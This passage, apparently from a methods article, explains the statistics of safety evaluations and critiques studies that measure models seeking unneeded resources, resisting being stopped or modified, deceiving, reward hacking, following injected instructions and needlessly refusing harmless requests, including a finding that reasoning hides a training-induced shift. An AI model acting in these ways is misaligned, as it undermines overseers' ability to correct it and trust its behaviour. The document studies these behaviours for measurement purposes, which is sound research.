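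In the last row of the table, the team uses the grader to choose which responses people label. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends spending human effort on cases where the grader is likely to be wrong. In this example, about half of the flagged responses are failures, compared with only about 1% of the unflagged ones, so it is far less certain whether a flagged response is a failure. The team labels 250 responses from each group in each arm, calculates each group's failure rate, and weights the rates by the groups' real sizes. The 250 unflagged responses would typically include fewer than six failures, so the interval is only approximate.

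Labeling only the flagged responses, as Schwinn and colleagues did, corrects for false flags but not for failures the grader missed. Multiplying each recorded rate by the share of flags that are right gives 18% × 0.50 = 9% without the intervention and 16.2% × 0.556 = 9% with it. This removes the false improvement, and with 500 labels per arm the standard error is only about 0.6 points. But if the intervention had made failures subtler, the team would never see the ones the grader missed.

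All these methods treat the human labels as correct, and Feng and colleagues caution that any bias in the labels carries over into the result. Labellers, too, can react to tone or expect one arm to be safer, which is another reason to hide the arm from them.

### How many labels can a grader save?

The test that Feng and colleagues devised for certifying a model can be less powerful than the human labels alone. If R is the model's true failure rate and α is the limit it must stay below, and there are many graded responses, they show that the grader helps only if

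(TPR − FPR)² > [α² × TPR(1 − TPR) ÷ R + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR) ÷ (1 − R)] ÷ [R(1 − R)]

If a model fails 5% of the time and the limit is 10%, the running example's grader is far from good enough. The left side is 0.64 and the right side is about 2. With the same TPR, the grader would need an FPR of about 2% or less. Feng and colleagues found that prediction-powered methods usually had more power than their own test in their experiments, but they prefer to estimate the error rates explicitly because this shows what is wrong with the grader and helps a team choose a better one.

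With PPI++ and unlimited graded responses, the share of human labels that a grader can save is the squared correlation between its verdicts and the labels. In the running example, this share is 0.39 without the intervention and 0.25 with it, the same as the reliabilities calculated at the start. Detecting the real fall from 10% to 5% would take about 285 labels per arm with the grader and 430 without it.

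According to *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that a grader no more accurate than the systems it evaluates cannot reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In a safety test, such a grader makes at least as many mistakes as the model has failures. Even if it catches every failure, so that all its mistakes are false alarms, at least half of its flags are wrong. In the running example, the grader judges about 90% of responses correctly and the model without the intervention responds safely about 90% of the time, so the 39% reduction in labels is consistent with this limit.

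This requirement gets harder to meet as models improve. For a model that fails on 1% of prompts, a grader has to be right about more than 99% of responses before it can save more than half the labels. But the limit can apply only to labels collected at random. In the earlier table, splitting 500 labels between flagged and unflagged responses gave the same precision as about 1,340 random labels, a saving of more than 60%. A team testing for rare failures therefore has more to gain from choosing carefully which responses people label than from grading more responses.

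### Can a team avoid labelling both arms?

A team could first test whether the grader's error rates differ between the arms and skip the correction if it finds no significant difference, but this is a weak safeguard. With 500 labels per arm, about 450 of them on acceptable responses, the test would detect a fall in the FPR from 10% to 8% only about 18% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 3,200 acceptable responses per arm. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in J with a confidence interval, but treats an interval that includes zero as a necessary condition for sharing labels, not a sufficient one. In the mathematics data, those intervals included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 and 8.9 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded the true difference.

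The UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* proposes a regression that estimates the effects of the grader and of other factors together. A simple version for pass-or-fail scores would be

log-odds of a flag = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × intervention + β₃ × grader × intervention

where "grader" is 1 for the automated grader and 0 for a human. β₁ measures how much stricter the grader is than people, β₂ is the effect of the intervention according to people, and β₃ is how far the grader's version of that effect departs from theirs. If the intervention does nothing but lower the FPR from 10% to 8%, β₂ is zero and β₃ is −0.13. The institute uses a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient, and the same approach can handle ten-point scales or counts of mistakes.

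β₃ can be nonzero even when the error rates are the same in both arms. In the original running example, where they are the same and the intervention halves the actual failures, β₃ is about +0.45 because the grader's false positives shrink the recorded effect. Without human labels, the regression can show that two automated graders disagree about an intervention, but not which of them is right.

Teams that test many interventions can use earlier comparisons to estimate how much the grader's error varies. Schultzberg compares the effect a grader records with the effect on a later outcome across many past changes, after subtracting the sampling noise in both. A safety team could do the same with human labels as the outcome. Suppose that in past comparisons the grader's differences matched the human ones on average, but the gap between them had a standard deviation of 1 point after subtracting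 sampling noise. With 6,900 responses per arm, the standard error of a new uncorrected difference would rise from 0.64 points to √(0.64² + 1²) = 1.2, and a recorded drop of 1.8 points would no longer be significant.

This works only if the new intervention resembles the old ones. If the record comes from changes to system prompts, the team can learn little from it about a new training method that makes a model's failures harder to recognise, and would still need fresh labels from both arms.

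## When is a statistically significant difference too small to matter?

Even when a grader is equally accurate in both arms, a significant difference may not be worth acting on. Suppose a new system prompt lowers a model's failure rate from 10% to 9.5%, and a perfect grader scores one response to each of many unrelated prompts. The test statistic is

z = difference ÷ standard error = difference × √n ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

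where n is the number of responses per arm and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the scores, as before. The difference and the variances stay the same however many responses the team collects, so z grows with the square root of n and the p-value falls towards zero. As *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* points out, this guarantees that a large enough sample will detect any effect, however irrelevant. The table gives the results for studies of four sizes, if each records a drop of exactly half a point:

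| Responses per arm | Standard error | z | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.33 points | 0.38 | 0.71 | −2.1 to 3.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.42 | 1.2 | 0.23 | −0.3 to 1.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.13 | 3.8 | 0.0002 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 11.9 | about 10⁻³² | 0.42 to 0.58 |

With automated grading, almost any team could afford the comparison in the third row. At the prices Messing paid, grading 200,000 responses would cost about $47. Generating the responses would probably cost more, and finding 100,000 unrelated prompts could be even harder.

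A p-value of 0.0002 sounds impressive, but the new system prompt leaves 19 out of every 20 failures in place. Cohen's h, a common measure of effect size for two proportions, is tiny here:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

For failure rates of 10% and 9.5%, h is about 0.017. By convention, even a "small" effect has an h of 0.2.

### Is any difference exactly zero?

Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, argued that two groups of people almost never have exactly the same average on anything, because so many influences affect it that they are very unlikely to cancel out. In data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors, he and David Lykken found a statistically significant relationship in 91% of the possible pairs of 45 assorted variables, such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking.

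Meehl saw a paradox in this. A theory in physics usually predicts a particular value, so a more precise experiment is a harder test of it. A theory in psychology often predicts only that one group will score higher than another. If some difference always exists, a sufficiently precise experiment will find it, and even a worthless theory will get the direction right half the time. More precise experiments therefore make the test easier to pass. This point is easy to miss. The blog post *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026) describes overlooking it, although Meehl put it in italics in the first paragraph of his paper.

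The claim that an intervention reduces failures also predicts only a direction. Suppose a team tries rewordings of a system prompt that have no real merit. Each one happens to raise or lower a failure rate of 10% by a small random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The chance that such a rewording will look like a significant improvement depends on the size of the test:

| Responses per arm | Chance of a significant improvement |
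|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 21% |
| 1,000,000 | 39% |

With even larger samples, the chance of a statistically significant improvement approaches 50%. Most of these improvements would be real, but they would be only a few tenths of a point and would not support the idea behind the rewording.

Psychologists call this background of small, real associations the crud factor. The usual definition, which *The regression trap* quotes, covers only correlational research, where researchers compare people as they find them. A safety comparison is an experiment, because the researchers decide which arm gets the intervention. Meehl thought the argument was still strong for true experiments, although the effects would usually be smaller. He made an exception for trivial changes, such as a slightly different word order in the instructions.

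That exception probably doesn't apply to language models. A model calculates the probability of each word from everything in its input, so rewording a system prompt will change those probabilities at least slightly. Over thousands of prompts, the changes are unlikely to cancel exactly. An effect of exactly zero is plausible only if the intervention doesn't change the responses, as with a filter that never blocks anything.

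In *Crud (Re)Defined* (2020), Orben and Lakens trace the history of the crud factor and warn that psychologists often understand it poorly and find it a convenient excuse for ignoring unwanted results. Measuring the size of background correlations makes it harder to use as an excuse. *The Crud Factor* proposes that researchers test whether a correlation stands out from the typical spread of correlations in their field, instead of whether it is zero. A safety team could similarly measure how much meaningless rewordings change the failure rate. If they change it by 0.3 points, as above, the combined standard error for the study with 100,000 responses per arm is √(0.3² + 0.13²) = 0.33 points. The half-point drop would then have a p-value of 0.13 instead of 0.0002.

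### What large samples are good for

Lin, Lucas and Shmueli described the danger of large samples in *Too Big to Fail* (2013), after the internet had given information systems researchers samples of well over 10,000. They surveyed large-sample studies in the field and found that many supported their hypotheses with only a low p-value and the sign of a coefficient.

Treating a statistically significant difference as an important one is a mistake, but collecting less data would not correct it. With 100,000 responses per arm, the 95% interval for the drop is 0.24 to 0.76 points, which shows that the drop is small. With 1,000 responses per arm, the interval is −2.1 to 3.1 points, so the system prompt might prevent nearly a third of failures or make them more common. The larger study is better evidence in every respect, including as evidence that the effect is small.

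*Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, a review of research on video games and aggression, endorses large samples "wholeheartedly". It quotes a critic, N. Brown, who says that researchers should use them to make estimates more precise, not "to prove that cats equal dogs".

Small samples also cause problems with p-values, which *Too Small to Succeed* (Aguirre-Urreta, Rönkkö and McIntosh, 2024) discusses. Small studies that reach significance exaggerate the effect, in this example by a factor of more than five with 1,000 responses per arm.

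A narrow confidence interval can still miss the true difference between the arms if the grader's error rates differ between them. The interval also doesn't account for how much the result would change with a different grader.

### Is half a point trivial?

Across a billion conversations like those in the test, lowering the failure rate by half a percentage point would prevent five million failures (95% interval: 2.4 million to 7.6 million). Few people would call that trivial, however small the effect size h is.

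Cohen's h does not account for how many conversations a model has or how much harm a failure does. It is also a poor guide to proportional improvements. Halving a failure rate from 10% to 5% gives an h of 0.19, and so does eliminating a failure that occurs in 0.9% of responses. Both values fall below 0.2, the conventional threshold for a small effect.

The next table compares h with simpler measures for four interventions. Relative risk is the failure rate with the intervention divided by the rate without it.

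| Failure rate without and with the intervention | Absolute difference | Relative risk | Cohen's h | Failures prevented per billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 9.5% | 0.5 points | 0.95 | 0.017 | 5 million |
| 10% and 5% | 5 points | 0.50 | 0.19 | 50 million |
| 0.9% and 0.4% | 0.5 points | 0.44 | 0.063 | 5 million |
| 0.002% and 0.001% | 0.001 points | 0.50 | 0.003 | 10,000 |

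The absolute difference determines how many failures an intervention prevents, and the relative risk is the share of failures that remains. The value of the improvement also depends on how harmful each failure is. Suppose the failures in the first row are mild flattery and those in the last row are instructions for making a weapon, each 1,000 times as harmful. Preventing 10,000 sets of weapon instructions would then do twice as much good as preventing five million instances of flattery.

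Severity can also vary within a single test. Suppose 1,000 responses without the intervention include 95 mild failures and five severe ones, and each severe failure does 100 times as much harm as a mild one. Preventing five mild failures would reduce total harm by less than 1%, while preventing the five severe ones would reduce it by 84%. Either way, the failure rate falls from 10% to 9.5%, and the p-value, relative risk and h are the same. A team should therefore report failures by severity as well as in total, even if there are too few severe failures to test separately with adequate power.

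These considerations can be combined in a rough formula:

expected harm = conversations × share that resemble the test × failure rate × average harm of a failure

Researchers choose test prompts that are likely to provoke failures. Such prompts may be rare in ordinary use, and the rarer they are, the fewer failures an intervention prevents. If only 1 conversation in 100 resembles the test, lowering the failure rate on these prompts by half a percentage point prevents 50,000 failures in a billion conversations, compared with five million if every conversation resembled the test.

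Safety interventions also have drawbacks, especially when they make a model refuse harmless requests. If the new system prompt makes the model refuse an extra 1% of the harmless requests in the other 990 million conversations, it causes 9.9 million needless refusals, or about 200 for every failure it prevents. It would then be worth using only if one failure does more harm than 200 needless refusals. An intervention with the same side effect that halved the failure rate from 10% to 5% would cause about 20 needless refusals for each failure prevented.

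The number of conversations doesn't change these ratios, because the failures prevented and the needless refusals both grow in proportion to it. Wider use favours an intervention only when it has fixed costs, such as the cost of training a model once.

### Choosing the smallest effect of interest

The same comparison can be turned round to find the smallest effect of interest, meaning the smallest difference that would change the decision:

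smallest effect of interest = cost of the intervention per test-like prompt ÷ harm of one failure

In the example, there are 99 harmless requests for every test-like prompt, and the intervention makes the model refuse 1% of them, which is 0.99 needless refusals. If a failure does as much harm as 100 needless refusals, the intervention has to lower the failure rate by about 1 point to be worthwhile, so half a point is too little. If a failure does as much harm as 1,000 refusals, the threshold is about 0.1 points, and half a point is well above it. Applying the formula still takes judgement, but people who disagree about an intervention can use it to find exactly what they disagree about.

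Psychologists have other methods for deciding whether a difference matters. One is to check whether people can perceive it. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of a textbook by Daniël Lakens, describes a study of whether women's faces become redder at their most fertile time, supposedly as a signal to men. The redness did increase, but not by enough for men to see it, so the theory failed. Another method is to ask patients whether they feel better, then find the change in test scores that corresponds to a noticeable improvement. For one depression questionnaire, this was a 17.5% reduction. A safety team that grades harm on a ten-point scale could similarly ask people which of two responses is worse, and find how far apart the scores must be before people notice a difference.

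To decide whether a difference is large enough to matter, Riesthuis and Cribbie (2025), in *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, recommend either weighing costs against benefits or seeking a consensus among experts, since both are feasible for most researchers. They advise against general benchmarks, which ignore context. For example, some psychologists treat any correlation below 0.1 as too small to matter. That rule would dismiss the intervention in the running example, which halves the failure rate, because the correlation between arm and failure is only about 0.095.

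Researchers often don't justify their choice of the smallest effect that matters. Riesthuis and Cribbie found 60 smallest effects of interest in published psychology studies. The researchers who ran those studies gave no justification for 29% of them and based another 25% on the effect sizes of earlier studies, which show how large effects usually are but not how large an effect must be to matter. In an earlier review that Riesthuis and Cribbie cite, researchers justified the limits within which they regarded a difference as negligible in only 23 of 122 studies.

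Researchers set 10% of the 60 thresholds after the study, and for another 17% the timing was unclear. A developer who chooses a threshold after seeing the results can set it low enough that the intended benefit counts and high enough that an unwanted side effect looks negligible. Developers can prevent this by deciding beforehand how many needless refusals are as bad as one failure, and using that figure to judge both the benefit and the side effect.

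### Testing against a limit instead of zero

In a minimum-effect test, researchers test whether the true difference is larger than the smallest effect of interest:

z = (recorded difference − smallest effect of interest) ÷ standard error

With a perfect grader, 1,000 responses per arm and a threshold of 1 point, a fall from 10% to 5% gives z = (5 − 1) ÷ 1.17 = 3.4, for a one-sided p-value of 0.0003. An imperfect grader shrinks the recorded difference, so the threshold has to shrink by the same factor. The running example's grader has a J of 0.8, so it records the 5-point fall as 4 points and a true difference of 1 point as 0.8 points. The test then gives z = (4 − 0.8) ÷ 1.64 = 1.95, and the p-value rises to about 0.025.

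A minimum-effect test needs a larger sample than a test against zero. With a perfect grader, a one-sided test of the running example needs about 340 responses per arm for 80% power if the threshold is zero, 530 if it is 1 point, and 2,100 if it is 3 points. Riesthuis and Cribbie found power calculations for only half of their 60 cases, and only seven of those calculations were for a minimum-effect test.

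Testing against a minimum also deals with Meehl's paradox. *Rationality in Psychological Research* (Serlin and Lapsley, 1985) proposed an early version of this approach, the good-enough principle, in response to Meehl. For the meritless rewordings described earlier, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 responses per arm lowers the chance of passing a minimum-effect test with a 1-point threshold from about 1% to 0.01%, but raises the chance of passing an ordinary test from 3% to 21%.

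An equivalence test reverses the question. Researchers specify a range of differences that they regard as negligible, such as −1 to 1 point, and run two one-sided tests. One tests whether the true difference is above −1 point, and the other whether it is below 1 point. For the fall from 10% to 9.5%, with 100,000 responses per arm, the results are

z = (0.5 + 1) ÷ 0.133 = 11.3 and z = (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.133 = 3.8

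Both test statistics far exceed 1.645, the critical value for a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the team can conclude that the difference lies between the limits.

The team would reach the same conclusion by checking whether the 90% interval, 0.28 to 0.72 points, lies entirely between −1 and 1. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in its own tail. The team doesn't need to correct for running two tests, since both must be significant.

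The half-point drop is significantly different from zero and significantly smaller than 1 point. The intervention very probably has an effect, but one too small to matter if 1 point was the right limit. With a limit of 0.1 points, the same data would show an effect large enough to matter.

### Why a non-significant result doesn't show that there is no effect

A p-value above 0.05 may mean that the true effect is negligible, or that the study was too small to detect an important one. Combining a test against zero with limits of ±1 point can separate these cases:

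| Recorded failure rates | Responses per arm | 90% interval for the drop | Significantly different from zero? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 9.5% | 1,000 | −1.7 to 2.7 points | No | Inconclusive |
| 10% and 9.9% | 100,000 | −0.1 to 0.3 | No | Any effect is negligible |
| 10% and 9.5% | 100,000 | 0.28 to 0.72 | Yes | A real but negligible effect |
| 10% and 8.5% | 10,000 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Yes | A real effect, perhaps large enough to matter |
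| 10% and 5% | 1,000 | 3.1 to 6.9 | Yes | An effect large enough to matter |

The first two studies would both report "no significant difference", but only the second supports the claim that the intervention makes no practical difference. Even that study doesn't prove the effect is exactly zero. Lakens advises researchers to state the limits whenever they report an equivalence test, because "no meaningful difference" can mean something quite different with limits of ±1 point than with ±5.

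The choice of test sometimes decides whether a result is significant. Kotawala found two models to be 0.46 points apart with a p-value of 0.049, but the exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.054. The 90% interval implied by the first p-value is about 0.1 to 0.8 points, so anyone who regards differences of less than 1 point as negligible can treat the models as equivalent on this benchmark, regardless of which p-value they use.

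Showing that a difference is negligible takes a lot of data. If both arms have a failure rate of 10%, an equivalence test with limits of ±1 point needs about 15,400 responses per arm for 80% power. If the true difference is half a point, the test needs about 43,500, because the difference is closer to the limit. If the true difference is exactly 1 point, no sample size is enough. With very large samples, the same data can show that a difference is statistically significant and that it is too small to matter.

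For side effects, a team usually needs only one of the two tests, called a non-inferiority test, because it only has to rule out a change for the worse. Suppose a model refuses 2% of harmless requests and the team wants to show that an intervention adds less than 1 point to that rate. If the intervention adds nothing, the team needs about 2,400 harmless prompts per arm for 80% power. With only 100 per arm and two refusals in each, it could report no significant increase in refusals, but the 90% interval would run from roughly −3 to 3 points. In the earlier example, with 99 harmless requests for every test-like prompt, a 3-point increase would mean about three needless refusals per test-like prompt. If a failure is as bad as 100 refusals, a 2-point reduction in failures would make up for only two of them.

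## How well do published comparisons of safety interventions measure their effects?

A reader can ask the same questions of any published comparison: what the researchers graded, what did the grading, whether they checked the grader in each arm, what counts as an independent observation, how many models they trained, what interval they gave, and how large an effect they could have missed. Kaplan designed a study around these kinds of questions to measure how further training changes a model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues used AI agents that invented training methods, and OpenAI trained its o3 model against deception. Both groups were mainly trying to reduce failures.

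### Measuring the same model twice

Kaplan tested two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which does not. Thirty questions test self-interest, meaning whether a model turns down resources or influence that its task does not require. Another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six wordings. A third set has 35 harmful requests from HarmBench.

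A larger language model, Llama 3.3 70B, sorts the replies into categories that Kaplan chose. For self-interest, the categories are seeking the extra resource, declining it and hedging, and Kaplan counts hedging as a failure. Counting hedges as acceptable would lower the failure rates and might also change the measured effects.

Every model answers every question twice. Both samples of answers come from the same model, so the true difference between them is zero and any measured difference is noise. Kaplan calls this a null test. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% intervals, which treat the question rather than the wording as the independent unit, excluded zero for 2 of the 40 arms. That is the number expected by chance, so the intervals are about the right width for this kind of noise.

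An inaccurate grader can still pass a null test. The grader in the running example would record a failure rate of about 18% in both samples, even though half its flags are wrong. The test also can't detect differential error, because the same model wrote both sets of replies in the same style.

The null test also missed a source of noise in Kaplan's study. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen on a second rented server, its failure rate on self-interest was 2.8 points higher, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.6. The gap shrank to 0.3 points when Kaplan excluded replies based on a misreading of the question, so the grading of those replies may have caused most of the gap. A stricter null test would repeat the whole procedure, including setting up the server and training the model, instead of only drawing new replies.

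### Known doses of harmful training data

An instrument should also detect changes. Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful, and compared each with the same model fine-tuned on correct answers to the same questions.

That choice of comparison arm matters because training on correct advice also changed the models. It lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points for Llama and by 31 points for Qwen with its reasoning switched off. If Kaplan had compared the harmful arms with the unmodified models, the measured effect of harmful advice would have wrongly included these drops.

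The table shows how much the failure rate on self-interest rose above that of the model trained on correct advice:

| Share of harmful answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 | – |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | – |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

With reasoning off, a model's failure rate rises steadily with the share of its medical training data that is harmful, which neither chance nor a fixed grader bias would easily produce. This trend doesn't show whether the size of the effect is measured accurately, though. Nobody knows how much more self-interested a model should become when three-quarters of its medical training is harmful, so a measured effect of 30 points could be too high or too low.

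Kaplan came closest to a true calibration on the medical advice itself. The classifier labelled all the known correct answers safe but caught only 77% of the known harmful ones. With reasoning off, it flagged harmful advice in 54% of the replies from Qwen trained on entirely harmful data. If it missed harmful replies at the same rate there, the true figure would be about 70%.

Most of the shift appeared only with reasoning off. At a dose of 75%, the trained model was 30 points worse than its comparison arm when reasoning was off, but indistinguishable from it when reasoning was on. In a separate run, a few sentences of reasoning (256 tokens, which are words or parts of words) cut the shift at that dose from 21 points to 5. A company that tested such a model with reasoning on, then turned reasoning off to save money, would have missed most of the shift, however many questions it asked.

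Some of the hiding may come from replies the grader never saw. The fine-tuned Qwen often ran out of tokens before it answered. This happened at least once on 30% of the prompts after training on correct advice and on 40% after training on entirely harmful advice. Kaplan discarded those attempts and asked again, up to three times. When Kaplan cut the reasoning off after 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the shift at the 75% dose was 4.4 points instead of 1.2 and was statistically significant.

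### Could grader error explain the shifts?

Kaplan checked the classifier on 60 replies. An AI assistant labelled all 60 and Kaplan labelled 20 of them, both without seeing the classifier's labels. On replies that took a clear position, the classifier's labels matched the reviewers' 96% of the time. Kaplan doesn't report agreement for each arm, and 60 replies across dozens of arms would be far too few to estimate it.

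The evidence for the largest shifts doesn't depend on such a check. If harmful training had not changed Qwen's real failure rate, one of the classifier's error rates would have had to differ by at least 43 percentage points between the arms to produce the measured shift. A second automated grader, which scored replies from 1 to 7, also detected every difference the classifier had detected between harmful and correct training. The two graders could share a bias, but a bias that large is unlikely.

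The smaller shifts are less certain. The classifier assigns a category to every reply, including replies that answer a different question. Excluding these replies removed between a quarter and a third of the paired replies for Llama. The main results held, but three marginal ones were no longer significant, including a 6-point effect of risky financial advice on Qwen.

### What Kaplan could have missed

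Kaplan reports the minimum detectable effect for each set of questions, which few studies do. With reasoning on, Qwen rarely fails, so its scores vary little and 30 questions are enough to detect a shift of about 3 points on self-interest. The smallest detectable shift is 6.5 to 8 points for Qwen with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 points for Llama. For the 35 harmful requests, it is 11 to 23 points.

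These questions are better suited to detecting harm than improvement. With reasoning on, Qwen trained on correct advice fails on only 3.4% of the self-interest prompts. Even an intervention that prevented all of these failures would produce a difference barely large enough to detect.

Kaplan also reports each null result as a bound, as in an equivalence test. For Qwen at the 75% dose with reasoning on, the 90% interval for the rise in failures runs from −0.9 to 2.9 points, within the limits of ±5. For the 25% dose with reasoning off, it runs from −0.3 to 9.2 points, past the upper limit, so that result is inconclusive. Kaplan acknowledges that the limits were not set before the measurements.

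The tighter bound leaves out differences between servers and variation between training runs. Kaplan measured the 75% model and its comparison arm on different servers, and a 3-point difference between servers could raise the bound from 2.9 to 5.9. Kaplan also trained a second model at three settings (Qwen at 75% and 100%, and Llama at 100%), and the paired results differed by 1.1, 0.3 and 5.3 points. Kaplan trained only one model per family on correct medical advice, so an unusual run there would shift every dose compared with it in the same direction. The narrow bound is therefore fair for the two models compared, but not for the effect of that training in general. If runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the 90% interval for the 75% dose widens to about −4 to 6.

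Kaplan's analysis of the noise needs a similar qualification. The classifier repeated 98.5% of its labels when it rescored 600 replies, so Kaplan concludes that more questions would improve precision much more than a better grader. But Kaplan's breakdown of the variability describes single replies, and a question's average combines 12 of them (six wordings, two samples each). For Qwen trained on entirely harmful data with reasoning off, real differences between questions account for 25% of the variability in single replies but about 70% of the variance in the overall average. Extra replies to the same questions would not reduce that part of the variance. With reasoning on and 75% harmful data, replies to the same question were no more alike than replies to different questions, so more replies would have helped about as much as more questions.

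### One score for everything

Before the main study, Kaplan ran a broader test of seven kinds of behaviour on Qwen. Training on entirely harmful data raised failures by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on accepting oversight, though the second result was borderline. The overall failure rate rose by only 2.6 points (95% interval −2.4 to 8.2), so a single summary score would have shown no detectable change.

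Averaging explains much of this, because it dilutes changes that occur in only a few dimensions. If two dimensions out of seven get worse by 18 and 16 points and the others stay the same, an equally weighted average rises by about 5 points. The interval implies that the overall score could reliably detect only a rise of about 7.6 points or more. A team that expects an intervention to affect one kind of failure should therefore name that kind in advance and test it separately.

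Kaplan picked the two dimensions because they had moved most, which would normally exaggerate their effects. To avoid this, Kaplan wrote new questions for the main study, and the 18-point shift on self-interest fell to 12 points.

Kaplan also calculates how large an effect earlier studies of harmful fine-tuning could detect, given that failure rates in this work are often below 1%. One such study used eight questions, so it had only eight independent observations, no matter how many replies it collected.

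The study is a single-author preprint on two models with 8 to 9 billion parameters each. It gives strong evidence that both models changed and that reasoning concealed the change in one of them. As Kaplan says, it is unknown how far reasoning conceals such changes in larger models.

### Training methods found by automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) first claimed that their agents' methods reduced ten kinds of failure while "preserving general capability". In a later version, they dropped "Reliably" from the title and claimed only that the methods *largely* preserve capability, which fits the data better.

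For each kind of failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed between 44 and 221 training methods and tried them on small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Every trained model was scored on three to five benchmarks, which averaged about 200 examples each. Some benchmarks are graded by fixed rules and others by a language model.

The main measure is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

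share achieved = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

The agents' target was the share of the possible improvement they achieved, averaged over the benchmarks as a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The winning results ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. The winning result for deception was 82%, which a model that answers honestly half the time would match by answering honestly 91% of the time.

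These winning scores are too high, because each is the highest of many noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and the noise in each score had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. A bias of that size would matter for the 26% on sycophancy but not for the 96% on reward hacking. The bias is smaller when the methods really do differ.

Chen and colleagues dealt with the problem by testing on benchmarks that the agents never saw. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on such a benchmark. If the methods had no effect on these benchmarks, the chance of ten successes in ten would be about 1 in 1,000. Each kind of failure counts as one independent observation, so ten successes imply, with 95% confidence, that the procedure would work for at least 74% of comparable failures. Existing benchmarks could already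 measure all ten failures, and the chosen model had plenty of room to improve on them, so the 74% figure doesn't extend to subtle or unknown failures.

The unseen benchmark was an important safeguard. In a side experiment, agents optimised performance on a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model processes). The winner achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but 2% and −12% on two others. Testing on more examples from the first benchmark would not have revealed the poor results on the others.

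### Audits of the trained models

Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool in which one language model invents situations to provoke a failure and another scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both jobs. For two kinds of failure, they audited methods from different places in the ranking, with 100 conversations for each method. Lower scores are safer:

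| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Trained with a method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Trained with a method a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Trained with a method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Trained with the winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The improvement on prompt injection is 6.6 points on a nine-point range. Judge error could produce that only if the judge mis-scored most of the conversations in one arm but not in the other. The improvement on deception is about 1.8 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.0 to 2.7 points if the untrained model's score is as precise as the winner's. Sampling noise can't explain an improvement that large, but a judge that rated the trained model's style as more honest might explain a good part of it.

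The study reports no check of this judge against human labels in either arm. People inspected about 25 responses from each benchmark before admitting it to the study. A grader that made no mistakes on 25 responses could still have an error rate as high as 11%. The inspection was also done before any training, so it can't show whether the grader treats the trained models' responses differently.

Among the deception methods, the top-ranked method did no better in the audit than one from the middle of the ranking. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.7 points in favour of the top-ranked method to 1.1 points against it, and the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 points or more. Chen and colleagues rightly leave open whether the extra optimisation achieved anything.

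The number of training runs also limits the comparison. The agents submitted one trained model per attempt, whereas Chen and colleagues trained each of 30 ideas from human researchers with three seeds. Retraining the chosen method on a larger model preserved the gain for every kind of failure, which is some evidence that the gains were not due to chance in a single run.

The study's claims about the agents' working conditions have much weaker support. Agents that could read one another's results achieved 23% of the possible improvement on sycophancy, and agents that could not achieved 17%. The unit of comparison is a whole search lasting many hours, and each condition had only one. When Chen and colleagues repeated a condition, the results varied by more than the differences between conditions, so they call the ranking suggestive.

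### What counted as preserving capability

Chen and colleagues checked for side effects by giving every trained model 300 general knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 instruction-following tests. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% interval on any of the three sets lay entirely below the original model's.

The winning models followed instructions less well for all ten kinds of failure. For five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points, yet every winner passed the capability check. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check misses drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points, and that it rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

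Part of this insensitivity comes from comparing two intervals instead of testing the difference. Suppose a model passes 60% of the 200 tests before training and 50% after. The intervals are 53% to 67% and 43% to 57%, which overlap, so the method passes. But the 10-point difference has a standard error of 4.9 points and a p-value of about 0.04. Both models answered the same prompts, and if their results correlate at 0.5, a paired test gives a p-value of about 0.004.

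The ten drops are also more convincing together than separately. If training had no effect on following instructions, the chance of a drop in all ten cases would be about 1 in 1,000. The ten trained models came from only five originals, so the drops are not fully independent, but even five drops out of five would happen by chance only about 1 time in 30.

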